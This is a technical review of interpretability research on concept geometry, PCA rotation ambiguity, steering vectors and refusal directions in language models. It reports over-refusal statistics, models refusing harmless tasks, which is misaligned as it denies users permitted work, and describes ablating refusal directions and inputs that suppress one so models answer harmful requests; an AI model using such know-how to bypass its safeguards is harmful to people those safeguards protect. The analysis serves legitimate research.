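A prominent claim about perpendicular concepts ran into this problem. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, argued that models represent a hierarchy of concepts with perpendicular vectors. For example, the vector for "mammal" should equal the vector for "animal" plus a refinement perpendicular to it. Adding the refinement then changes which kind of animal the model represents without changing whether it represents an animal. They tested this on 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, using the vectors with which Google's Gemma model scores each possible next token. They first whitened these vectors, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. The refinements were nearly perpendicular to the broader concepts, as predicted.

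*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) applied the same code to cases where the pattern should not appear. Joy and sadness came out nearly perpendicular, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. So did nonsense categories of unrelated objects. The pattern appeared even when random vectors replaced Gemma's trained ones.

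Six tokens, a to f, are enough to show why. Suppose whitening has made their vectors perpendicular and equally long, which it can do exactly when there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. Invent a category, "blegg", that contains a, b and c, and a subcategory, "lant", that contains only a. If each category's vector is the average of its members' vectors, then

blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

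The refinement is perpendicular to the category even though both are made up. Whitening can't make all of Gemma's token vectors exactly perpendicular, because its vocabulary is much larger than its 2,048 dimensions, but most pairs of vectors in a space that large are nearly perpendicular anyway.

In reply, Kiho Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and added some. When Park paired each concept with a random parent, the cosine was no longer near zero, so the pattern does not hold for just any two vectors. An unrelated parent p shares almost nothing with the child w, so (w − p)·p is close to −‖p‖² and clearly negative. A true parent gives zero because the child's vector contains the parent's. But the same is true of "lant" and "blegg", since a category's vector is built from its members. The random-parent baseline therefore shows that the vectors reflect category membership,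 but not that the model uses the categories.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) offers an explanation that fits both results. Words that are closer in WordNet's hierarchy appear together more often in text. Nava and Wyart built vectors from a simple formula for this tendency, without a language model, and ran Park and colleagues' test on them. The refinements were again close to perpendicular to their parents, and random parents again gave a different result. On this account, the geometry is a real property of Gemma's vectors but can arise from word statistics without any mechanism for handling hierarchies.

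The theory also predicts the principal components of such vectors. Among words for organisms, one of the leading components separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. These components are easy to interpret, but the statistics of the text are enough to explain them.

### Perpendicular directions that affect each other

Perpendicularity still matters for interventions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states that researchers can change two features independently only if their directions are perpendicular. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) shows that almost perpendicular feature directions limit an intervention's side effects in a model whose outputs depend linearly on its features. Both statements apply to directions already known to be features, so they don't imply that any two perpendicular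 directions are separate features. They also don't account for the effects of nonlinear later layers.

Even a linear layer can make one direction affect another that is perpendicular to it. Suppose an activation is (2, 1) and the next layer adds half of the first coordinate to the second, giving (2, 2). If a researcher ablates the first coordinate by setting it to zero, the layer receives (0, 1) and outputs (0, 1). The ablation doesn't change the second coordinate immediately, but after the layer that coordinate is 1 instead of 2.

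Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues looked for this effect in chat models in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025). They used optimization to find a direction that influences refusal and is exactly perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction. They then ablated each direction in turn and measured how strongly the other was present in the activations at every layer on 128 harmful requests. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

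They therefore proposed a stricter test, which they call representational independence. Two directions λ and μ pass it if ablating one never changes how strongly the other is present. In symbols, for every layer under study,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x without μ, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x without λ, μ)

where x is the ordinary activation and "x without μ" is the activation at that layer when μ has been ablated throughout the model. This covers indirect effects that build up over several layers, which the angle between λ and μ cannot reveal. In practice the equalities hold only approximately. Ablation shortens an activation slightly, which by itself raises its cosine with every perpendicular direction it points toward.

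Wollschläger and colleagues then found, in each model they tested, several directions that influence refusal and are independent, in this sense, of the difference of means and of each other. Each one alone affected refusal far more than a random direction did, though those found later had smaller effects. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect grew as they combined more of the directions, and with four or more it exceeded that of the difference of means. Combining difference-of-means directions from several layers did not produce this increase. They also found text inputs that greatly reduced the presence of the first of these directions. With those inputs, the model failed to refuse 36 percent of harmful requests, about the same share as when they intervened on the direction itself.

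Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms produce refusal. Their experiments show that the difference of means leaves out part of what influences refusal, and the last test makes it unlikely that the first new direction is a part of the space the model never uses. But representational independence only means that the directions don't influence each other, and they could still feed into the same variable. Suppose refusal depends only on a total, 3x + y, that later layers compute, and that harmful and harmless requests differ on average only in x. The difference of means is then (1, 0). A request with the activation (2, 2) has a total of 8. Removing x lowers the total to 2, removing y lowers it to 6, and removing both lowers it to 0. The two axes are independent and their effects add up, but the model computes only one quantity from them. Wollschläger and colleagues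 acknowledge the related limitation that they optimized all the directions toward the same target responses.

### Eight hundred vectors that make a model write code

In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (2024), Jacob G-W reports an extreme case of perpendicular directions having the same effect. G-W started with a vector that makes Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model, answer in code when added at layer 8. G-W then searched for a second vector that was perpendicular to the first but produced nearly the same activations at layer 16, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on. The model's activations have 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 vectors can all be perpendicular to each other. The search produced 1,558 before their lengths fell toward zero. Roughly the first 800 made the model write code, mostly in Python.

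It is implausible that the model has 800 separate features for writing code. G-W suggested that it might store several copies of a common feature so that it can use whichever one interferes least with everything else. If so, more common behaviors should have more vectors. But G-W also found about 800 vectors that made the model answer as if it were an alien species, which is surely a rarer behavior than writing code. G-W also considered whether the vectors might be artificial inputs that exploit the model without resembling anything it normally computes. In support of this, the new vectors needed a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original, and stopped working when G-W shortened them to 7. But they worked on a variety of prompts, which is evidence against it.

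Readers of the post proposed that there is only one direction for code and that each vector has a small component along it. One reader first guessed that each vector's cosine with the code direction might be 0.3. Another pointed out that only about 11 perpendicular vectors can have a cosine that large with the same direction, because of the limit on squared cosines used in the table above. For 800 vectors, the shared cosine can be at most about 0.035, which gives a vector of length 20 a component of only 0.7 along the code direction. That could still be enough, because the original vector would have the same component if its cosine with the code direction were 0.1. The proposal would also explain why the new vectors are so long, since nearly all of their length goes into making them perpendicular to one another.

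The averages also fit this explanation. When G-W averaged the first 20 vectors, the model refused the request instead of writing code, because the average of 20 perpendicular vectors of length 20 has a length of about 4.5, which is too short to work. When G-W scaled the average back up, the model wrote code again, as one would expect if the vectors share a component.

This explanation is easy to test with random vectors. A random vector of length 20 in this space has a component of at least 0.7 along any given direction about 5 percent of the time. If a component that large is enough to make the model write code, about 5 percent of random vectors of that length should do so. If far fewer do, the effect must depend on more than one direction.

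Another reader attributed the result to the layers in between, which can map very different inputs to nearly the same output. This reader found that the code vectors led to similar activations at layer 16, while random vectors did not. The search had selected the code vectors for producing those similar activations, so the finding confirms that the search worked but doesn't explain why so many solutions exist. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues that many directions barely affect the output, so adding them to a steering vector changes its angle but barely changes its effect. This may be part of the reason there are so many solutions.

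## Are the axes unique, or only the space they span?

In the earlier example, two features at 60 degrees gave the activations a variance of 1.5 along one axis and 0.5 along the other. PCA returned these axes instead of the feature directions. Variances and covariances alone can't identify them, because many pairs of feature directions produce the same values.

Factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few unobserved factors, has the same problem. It models an activation x as

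x = Λf + ε

where f holds the strengths of the factors, each column of the matrix Λ is one factor's direction, and ε is noise. The factors are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so the covariance of x is ΛΛᵀ plus the covariance of the noise. Now replace Λ with ΛR, where R is any rotation. Since RRᵀ is the identity matrix,

(ΛR)(ΛR)ᵀ = ΛRRᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ

The rotated factors fit the covariance exactly as well as the original ones. This is called rotation ambiguity, and the table shows it for three pairs of directions in the example.

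| Pair of directions | Variance along the first axis | Variance along the second axis | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The features: (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5) | 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 |
| The principal components, scaled: (1.22, 0) and (0, 0.71) | 1.5 + 0 = 1.5 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 |
| Another rotation: (1.18, 0.18) and (0.32, −0.68) | 1.4 + 0.1 = 1.5 | 0.03 + 0.47 = 0.5 | 0.22 − 0.22 = 0 |

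PCA produces a unique set of axes only because it also requires them to be perpendicular and ranked by variance. These requirements are conventions, and the data provide no evidence that a model's features follow them. Pan and colleagues' theorem doesn't single out particular axes either, since it applies equally to every direction in the span.

### When two variances are close

Ranking by variance works only if the variances differ by more than their sampling error. The variance along a principal component is its eigenvalue. In 1982, the climate scientist Gerald North and colleagues gave a rule of thumb for how accurately a sample determines it. With N independent examples, the error in an eigenvalue λ is about

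λ × √(2/N)

If the gap between an eigenvalue and the next one is no larger than its sampling error, we can't reliably distinguish the two components from the sample. A 2010 reply on the mailing list for NCL, a programming language for climate data, implements this comparison in a few lines of code.

Suppose a researcher has 256 activation differences, and the top two eigenvalues are 10 and 9.5. If the data are roughly normal, the standard error of the first eigenvalue is about 10 × √(2/256), or 0.88. The gap between the two eigenvalues is only 0.5, so another 256 prompts could easily reverse the order of the components or return two blends of them.

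| True second eigenvalue | Gap | Chance that the first component lies closer to the wrong axis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | close to zero |
| 8 | 2 | 4 percent |
| 9 | 1 | 20 percent |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 34 percent |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 47 percent |

Reducing the error to the gap between eigenvalues of 10 and 9.5 would take 800 examples, and even then the first component would lie closer to the wrong axis in nearly a quarter of samples. The examples also have to be independent, so 256 prompts written from ten templates may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones. *On sampling errors in empirical orthogonal functions* (2005) adds that the error in a component's direction depends on the ratio of the two eigenvalues, so 100 and 95 are as hard to separate as 10 and 9.5.

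When two components have nearly equal eigenvalues, the plane they span can be stable even though the individual axes are not, provided the third eigenvalue is much smaller. Gille, in *Details and Variations on Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, therefore advises treating such components as a coupled pair rather than individually. In a language model, ablating the plane has the same effect whichever two axes PCA returns for it. But steering along one axis, or naming it after the prompts with the highest values, depends on an arbitrary choice of axes within the plane.

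Climate scientists can observe this instability directly, because they run the same simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions. Shields, DeSantis and colleagues, in *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data*, looked at two pressure patterns in the Southern Hemisphere. In data based on observations, the shares of variance they explain differ by only about one percentage point. In simulations with the climate model CESM2, the two patterns came out in the opposite order 54 percent of the time. The figure for other models ranged from 0 to 93 percent, though it depended heavily on which simulations the researchers included. (A figure of 93 percent suggests that the model ranks the patterns consistently but in the opposite order from the observations.)

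Shields and colleagues also compared components from overlapping 100-year periods in three simulations of the North Atlantic region. The first component had a correlation above 0.8 in at least 88 percent of the pairs of periods, but the third did in only 30 to 44 percent, partly because the simulated climate was changing. Lu and colleagues' lower-ranked role components also agreed less across models. For their 377 role vectors in Llama, North's rule gives an error of about 7 percent of each eigenvalue, so neighboring components whose eigenvalues differ by less than that may not have stable individual axes. This is only a rough guide because the roles were chosen rather than randomly sampled.

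### How independent or sparse sources can fix the axes

PCA and factor analysis use only variances and covariances, so resolving the ambiguity requires some other property of the data. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the data vary independently, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Monahan, Fyfe and colleagues (2009), in *Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, give the example of a normally distributed quantity a with mean zero and its square, b = a², which are uncorrelated even though a determines b exactly.

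ICA first whitens the activations. For the features at 60 degrees, this means dividing the two coordinates by their standard deviations, 1.22 and 0.71. The feature directions become (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which are perpendicular, so ICA only has to find the right rotation. But if the features' strengths are normally distributed, the whitened activations form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so no method can recover the features from the activations alone.

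Now suppose that each feature is absent from 90 percent of prompts and otherwise has a strength of 3.2 or −3.2, which keeps its variance at about 1. Most of the nonzero activations form a cross, with one arm along each feature. A coordinate along either arm is nonzero for 10 percent of prompts. Turning the axes by 45 degrees makes each coordinate a mix of the two features, which is nonzero for 18.5 percent of prompts.

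One common measure of this property is excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution and high for values that are usually zero and occasionally large. Here it is 7 along the features and 3.5 along axes turned by 45 degrees. ICA picks the rotation with the highest excess kurtosis and then reverses the whitening, which recovers both features at their original angle of 60 degrees, something PCA can't do with any amount of data.

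Sparse coding, the idea behind SAEs, relies on the same property and, unlike basic ICA, can find more features than there are dimensions. *Sparse component analysis* (Musacchio, 2026) describes a similar approach in neuroscience, a method by Zimnik and colleagues that looks for components of brain activity that are active only briefly. The reasoning is that separate computations often happen at separate times, while the directions with the most variance may mix several of them.

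These methods replace PCA's assumptions with others that can also be wrong. ICA, for example, assumes that the components vary independently, but harmful content and fictional framing probably don't in a set of jailbreak prompts, since people who write jailbreaks often use one to disguise the other. Monahan and colleagues point out that ICA and related methods share a basic limitation with PCA, because none of them uses any physical understanding of the system. Apollo Research makes much the same objection to relying on activations alone.

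### Stable axes that still mislead

Meteorologists have used PCA since Edward Lorenz introduced it to the field in 1956. They call the components empirical orthogonal functions, and many have interpreted each one as a separate physical process. Monahan and colleagues show why this interpretation is often wrong, even when researchers know the true variances.

In one of their examples, x, y and z are atmospheric readings over the North Atlantic, the Arctic and the North Pacific. The Atlantic and Pacific readings vary independently, each with variance 1, and the Arctic reading is y = −x − z. The covariance matrix is

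| | Atlantic | Arctic | Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Arctic | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Pacific | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The Atlantic and Pacific are unrelated, and PCA combines them only because each affects the Arctic. The first component, proportional to (1, −2, 1), explains 75 percent of the variance and looks like a single pattern across the hemisphere, in which both oceans rise while the Arctic falls. The second component, (1, 0, −1), explains the other 25 percent. With eigenvalues of 3 and 1, these axes easily pass North's test, so a stable component can still blend independent sources.

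Components can also be meaningful together without being meaningful separately. Monahan and colleagues use the example of a planet in an elliptical orbit. PCA of its positions returns the long and short axes of the ellipse, which together define the plane of the orbit. A theory of motion along the long axis alone would explain the orbit poorly, because the planet never moves along just that axis. Similarly, two components of refusal might together contain everything the model computes about a request, even if no later layer uses either one as a separate variable.

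In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) present three datasets that have the same principal components: a single normally distributed cloud, a combination of several such clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur. A researcher who saw only the components couldn't tell which dataset they came from.

Their article comments on a 2023 study in which Maxwell Shinn described "phantom oscillations." PCA of signals that change smoothly over time or space often produces components that look like waves, even though nothing in the data oscillates. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) explains that these can be recognized because each component has its own frequency and lower-frequency components explain more variance. The paper uses this description to argue that the structure in the components of its own networks is not such an artifact.

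Small differences in timing can have a similar effect. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all follow the same signal z(t), except that neuron i is shifted by a small time τᵢ. If aᵢ is the strength of that neuron's response, its activity is approximately

aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

where z′ is the signal's rate of change. Without the shifts there would be one component. With them, PCA also finds a component that follows z′, and larger shifts add more. A researcher might mistake these for separate brain processes. The same could happen with a language model if the concept appears a few tokens earlier in some prompts than in others and the researcher applies PCA across token positions.

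PCA can produce regular curves from random data. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) applied PCA to a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The position along the k-th component closely followed a cosine with k half-waves. For a long walk in many dimensions, the first component explains about 61 percent of the variance and the second about 15 percent, so neither regular curves nor a few strong components are evidence of a pattern.

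This matters for plots of how a model changes during training, or of how activations change from layer to layer. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns that turning points in such plots may not reflect anything meaningful, and interprets the turning points in its own plots only because a separate measure of performance shows the same trend. The post *the purposeful drunkard* makes a similar point about layers, since each layer adds its output to the residual stream much as a random walk adds steps. Most components discussed so far don't have this problem because they come from separate prompts or roles with no natural order.

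### Can behavior identify a steering vector?

Sohan Venkatesh and Ashish Kurapath argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that the model's behavior can't determine which direction is the right one either. They consider a researcher who can read and change the activations at one layer and observe the effect on the output.

Their proof uses a linear approximation for small changes. Adding a vector v with strength α changes the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens by about αJv. The matrix J, called the Jacobian, records how strongly each score responds to each coordinate of the activation. If there is a direction v₀ that the scores ignore, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

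J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Directions that don't affect the scores make up the null space of J. For example, if the scores depend only on the first two of three coordinates, then (1, 2, 0), (1, 2, 5) and (1, 2, −40) all have the same effect. A researcher who observes only the output can't tell which is the model's true direction for the concept.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion requires a direction that has no effect on the model's output, and the proof's stated assumptions don't guarantee one. J has a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each coordinate of the activation. It has far more rows than columns, so every direction could affect the output, at least weakly. J also changes from prompt to prompt. If only the second coordinate has no effect on one prompt's output, and only the third has no effect on another's, then every direction affects at least one of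 the two outputs, and testing both prompts would remove the ambiguity. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that prompts share most of their null space, but they don't measure the overlap.

The ambiguity is also limited. All the equivalent vectors in the example share the part (1, 2) and differ only in a coordinate that doesn't affect the output, so there is a unique shortest one, (1, 2, 0). The proof therefore shows that part of a steering vector may be irrelevant to the output, and that we can't tell from the output alone whether that part belongs to the concept. It doesn't show that two directions with different effects on the model could equally well be the cause of a behavior.

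The ambiguity grows when researchers measure only one aspect of the output. Suppose a vector v changes a sentiment score by g·v, where g points in the direction that raises the score fastest. Every vector with the same component along g has the same measured effect. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, this leaves 4,095 dimensions undetermined, even if all of them affect the model's output.

### What the steering experiments show

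Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a difference of means from 50 contrastive pairs at the model's middle layer. Automatic classifiers then scored the steered models' text. They compared pairs of steering vectors using Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores, and regarded values below 0.2 as negligible.

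The main experiment added a random perpendicular vector to the mean difference. With ten random vectors per trait, the average size of d was 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen. If each average that d compares came from 100 independent scores, chance alone would produce about 0.11, so the added vector had little or no measurable effect on the traits.

They also compared the mean difference with a first principal component. The cosine similarity was −0.54 for sentiment in Llama and up to 0.32 in the other cases. The size of d was below 0.2 in eight of the ten cases and reached 0.25 in the other two.

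These results are weaker evidence than they seem. The checks below use only the numbers and methods the paper reports, but the paper does not include these checks.

The random vectors would have had little effect even if each trait had exactly one true direction, because a random vector in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a model with one sentiment direction from a model with many.

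Similar effects may also mean that both vectors did little. The tables of trait scores compare two steered versions of a model with each other but not with the unsteered model. If the mean difference had raised the sentiment score by only 0.1 standard deviations and the principal component had done nothing, d would be 0.1 and the two would count as equivalent. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that their vectors reliably steer the models, so this may not apply to every trait, but the comparison needs each vector's effect size relative to the unsteered model.

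The sign of a principal component is arbitrary. Reversing the component for sentiment in Llama would change the cosine from −0.54 to 0.54, so the negative sign is meaningful only if the researchers used the labels to choose the component's sign.

Another problem is how they estimated the null space. They recorded activations for 200 prompts and counted the directions in which these varied noticeably. But 200 activations can't vary in more than 200 directions, so at least 95 percent of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would appear to be in the null space regardless of how the model used them. The estimate also uses activations instead of the Jacobian, but steering along a direction in which activations rarely vary may still have a large effect on the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't check whether the two kinds of null space coincide.

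The published null-space fractions don't match the stated formula, (d − rank)/d. For Llama, d is 4,096 and one reported rank is 57, which gives 98.6 percent, but the table lists 94.3 percent. For Qwen, d is 2,048 and a rank of 139 gives 93.2 percent, but the table lists 86.1 percent. All six values equal 1 − rank/1000, as if both models had 1,000 dimensions. The published values are therefore unreliable, although the error doesn't favor the paper's conclusion, since correcting it would make the supposed null space larger.

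The last experiment directly measured how much the next-token scores changed when a perpendicular vector was added to v, and when v was replaced by a random vector of the same length. The first change was 0.67 to 0.73 times the second in Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 times in Llama. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that perpendicular vectors disturb the output less than random ones do, but geometry explains most of this difference. If every vector has length 1, adding a perpendicular vector moves the activation by 1, while replacing v with a random vector, which is nearly perpendicular to v, moves it by about √2. If the model responded equally to all directions, the ratio would therefore be about 1/√2, or 0.71.

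Llama's lower ratios have a similar explanation. Replacing v removes its effect and adds that of the random vector. If these two changes in the scores are roughly perpendicular, the Pythagorean theorem gives the size of the total change. This prediction is within about 15 percent of the reported value for every trait in both models.

The same data are evidence against a large null space. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as v moved the scores 85 to 105 percent as far as steering with v did in Qwen, and 54 to 84 percent as far in Llama. The perpendicular vectors changed what the models were likely to write, even though the trait classifiers barely detected the change.

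One exception remains unexplained. Venkatesh and Kurapath repeated the perpendicular test on different kinds of prompts, and d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts like those used to extract the vectors. They attribute this to noisier classifiers for these traits, but d already divides by the spread of the scores, so extra noise should make a real difference look smaller.

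The experiments do support the modest conclusion that a trait score can't identify a unique steering vector, because many different vectors produce about the same score. Jacob G-W's 800 perpendicular code vectors are stronger evidence, since each had an obvious effect on its own. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that further constraints, such as sparsity or independence, might identify the right direction, but they didn't test any.

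### Rotation between training runs

The same paper describes another ambiguity, in the weights. Suppose someone multiplies every activation at one layer by an invertible matrix A and changes the next layer's weights to undo it. The new model gives the same outputs, but its steering vector is Av instead of v. In a transformer, normalization steps rescale each activation according to its size, so in practice A usually has to be a rotation. Two models could therefore behave identically and have entirely different vectors for the same concept.

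McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, asks whether this happens when models are trained separately. The main test used nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, that differ only in their starting weights and other random choices in training. McCann trained an SAE on one copy's activations and applied it to the others. In most layers, the explained variance was negative, meaning the SAE's reconstructions were less accurate than using the average activation for every input.

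McCann then found the rotation that best matched one copy's activations to another's on the same text. After this rotation, the SAE's explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The fitted rotations were also very large. For a rotation R in d dimensions, the squared distance from the identity matrix is

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

where tr(R) is the sum of the diagonal entries. A random rotation has a trace near zero, so with 512 dimensions the expected distance is √1024, or 32. The average over all pairs and layers was 31.99.

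This agreement shows only that the trace is near zero, which doesn't establish that the rotations are random. Swapping the coordinates in pairs, which isn't random, also gives a trace of zero. McCann also compared the angles of the fitted rotations with those of random ones and found a close match. This rules out pairwise swaps, but the angles don't show which directions a rotation moves. In directions where the activations hardly vary, the fitted rotation may also be mostly noise.

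Another of McCann's results is evidence against random rotations. In the middle layers, dictionary directions from SAEs trained on different copies had an average best cosine similarity above 0.9, without first rotating one copy to match the other. If the copies differed by a random rotation, the best match among thousands of entries would typically have a cosine below 0.2. However, the SAEs may have shared a random initialization and kept part of it through training, in which case the high similarity would be weak evidence about the models.

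Good reconstruction also doesn't show that individual features match. In a much smaller model trained on sequences of brackets, McCann gave an SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, and the SAE still explained 94 to 98 percent of the variance. So the rotation may mainly match the models' covariances, which don't determine the features (see the first table). In Pythia, McCann also measured whether each SAE entry responded to the same text in both copies. Rotation raised the average correlation from below 0.1 to between 0.25 and 0.44, which is still far from a full match.

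A cosine similarity between raw vectors from two separately trained models is therefore almost no evidence of whether they represent the same concept. Comparisons based on angles within each model, such as Lu and colleagues' role loadings, are safer, because rotating all of a model's vectors leaves the angles between them unchanged. Researchers can instead fit a rotation between the two models first, but a rotation in 512 dimensions has about 131,000 adjustable values, so they should test the match on text that wasn't used for fitting.

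Steering vectors also failed to transfer directly. When McCann applied vectors for sentiment and two other contrasts from one Pythia copy to another without rotating them, the vectors disturbed the output 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original copy. McCann recommends rotating the vectors first but reports no results for doing so.

Versions of a model from the same training run differ less than separately trained copies do. Between an early and a late checkpoint of one Pythia copy, the fitted rotation's distance from the identity was 16.81, about half the value for separately trained copies, but the early checkpoint's SAE still failed on the later one until McCann applied the rotation. Short fine-tuning probably changes the axes much less, which would fit the high cosine similarities that Lu and colleagues found between the base and chat versions of Gemma. McCann tested only models up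 to 70 million parameters, so we don't know whether separately trained large models also differ mainly by a rotation.

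## How much the directions depend on the data and the layer

Even within a single model, the direction for a behavior can change with the sample of prompts, the kinds of prompts being compared, and the layer. In studies of refusal, drawing new prompts of the same kinds barely changes the direction, but comparing different kinds of prompts can produce a nearly perpendicular one.

### Four groups of requests

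The usual refusal direction is the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful requests it refuses and on harmless requests it answers, so it mixes harmfulness with refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) separated the two properties by sorting requests to Gemma 2 9B into four groups, based on whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it.

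They computed a reference direction for the usual contrast from about 12,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless requests. They then computed a direction from each of 100 samples of 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. These directions had an average cosine of 0.96 with the reference, and the lowest was 0.90. (A summary table in the same paper lists an average of 0.92, which would not change the conclusion.) But when they compared refused and answered requests among only the harmless ones, the directions had an average cosine of just 0.10 with the reference.

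| What changes | Average cosine with the usual direction | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| New samples of 32 requests per group | 0.96 | 16° |
| The same contrast in another dataset | 0.70 | 46° |
| Refused minus answered, harmful requests only | 0.47 | 62° |
| Refused minus answered, harmless requests only | 0.10 | 84° |

Noise doesn't explain the low cosine in the last row. Independent estimates of the direction for harmless requests had a cosine of 0.77 with each other, but averaging many of them raised the cosine with the usual direction only to 0.12. A direction computed from a few dozen prompts can therefore be stable and still depend heavily on which groups the researcher chose to compare.

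Simple algebra shows what the usual direction combines. If μ is the average activation of a group, then

μ(harmful, refused) − μ(harmless, answered) = [μ(harmful, refused) − μ(harmful, answered)] + [μ(harmful, answered) − μ(harmless, answered)]

The first bracket is the effect of refusal among harmful requests, and the second is the effect of harmfulness among answered requests. The first bracket had a cosine of only 0.28 with the difference between refused and answered harmless requests. The two would be equal if refusing added the same vector to every activation. So Gemma's activations seem to differ between warranted and mistaken refusals in more than the harmfulness of the request. But this is not a controlled experiment, because Gemma's own responses determine the groups. The harmful requests it answers are probably less blatant than the ones it refuses, so the first bracket may partly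 reflect how blatant a request is.

The dataset also matters when the contrast stays the same. XSTest is a collection of unsafe prompts and safe ones with similar wording. The usual contrast on XSTest gave a direction about 46 degrees from those found in the original data, even with more than 150 examples in each group.

### Different kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues also computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions, tasks the model can't perform and questions that treat it as human. Directions from repeated samples of the same kind had average cosine similarities above 0.95. Between different kinds, the similarities ranged from 0.92 (hate speech and help with crimes) to −0.06 (incomplete questions and harmless prompts that sound unsafe).

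Many of these cosines were between 0.4 and 0.6, but they could be this high without a shared refusal component, because most of the directions were computed by subtracting averages from the same pool of harmless prompts. If three group averages are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The directions from one corner to the other two then have a cosine of 0.5 regardless of what the groups contain, so evidence for a shared component has to come from interventions.

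With strong steering, all 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92 percent of requests, harmful or not. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control for whether the model refuses. However, when a model refuses nearly everything, the directions' effects on refusal can't differ much. At a lower strength, Gemma refused 91 to 99 percent of harmful requests, depending on the direction, but 38 to 82 percent of harmless ones.

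Steering Gemma with the directions also changed the reasons it gave for refusing. With the direction for questions that treat the model as human, every classified refusal cited the model's limitations. With the direction for help with crimes, 88 percent cited safety or ethics. To test whether the prompts' topics caused this difference, some prompts were rewritten to invite another kind of refusal on the same topic. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited its limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites had small effects in the intended direction and two had none, so the topic explains at most part of the difference.

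In experiments that weakened refusals, a direction computed from one kind of request often had little effect on the other kinds, especially in Gemma. Directions computed from a mix of all the kinds usually had broader effects, but in one model these effects varied by 47 percentage points between random draws of prompts. So even when the angles within each kind are stable, a direction from a small mixed sample may not have a stable effect on behavior.

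Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" In Gemma 2 9B, they trained one classifier to separate each kind from neutral questions, and the two classifier directions had a cosine similarity of 0.25. The 0.25 is hard to interpret because, with only ten prompts of each kind, many directions separate the groups perfectly. Even for the harmful prompts alone, the classifier direction and the difference of means had a cosine similarity of 0.68.

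Their steering experiment is more informative. While Gemma responded to questions about itself, they added the difference of means between harmful and neutral prompts. Gemma still refused more than 80 percent of the questions, but phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random vectors of the same length produced at most 2.2. Gemma now warned that the information could cause harm instead of describing itself as a language model. Adding the direction for questions about the model while Gemma responded to harmful requests changed its wording much less. The direction from harmful prompts therefore affects how Gemma phrases a refusal as well as whether it refuses.

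### Mistaken refusals and the task

Over-refusal is when a model refuses a harmless task, such as translating a sentence about violence, because the content sounds dangerous. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied it in Llama 3.1 8B using tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. At layer 17, the over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the usual refusal direction.

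In the middle layers, the activations clustered mainly by task. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how much closer points are to their own group than to the nearest other group. It was 0.45 for tasks but only 0.17 for refused and answered prompts within a task. Maskey and colleagues conclude that over-refusal is a small shift whose direction depends on the task. In line with this, intervening on the usual direction reduced warranted refusals by 45 percentage points and mistaken ones by only 30. A method that took the task into account eliminated the mistaken refusals in their test but also reduced the warranted ones by 35 points.

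The evidence that the direction varies by task is limited, because all 48 over-refusals in the main dataset came from two tasks. Maskey and colleagues also report that over-refusals need more principal components than harmful refusals to explain 80 percent of the variance. But they applied PCA to the activations of refused prompts rather than to the differences between refused and answered prompts, so the number of components also reflects variation in task and content that may be unrelated to refusal.

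### How the mixture of prompts sets the components

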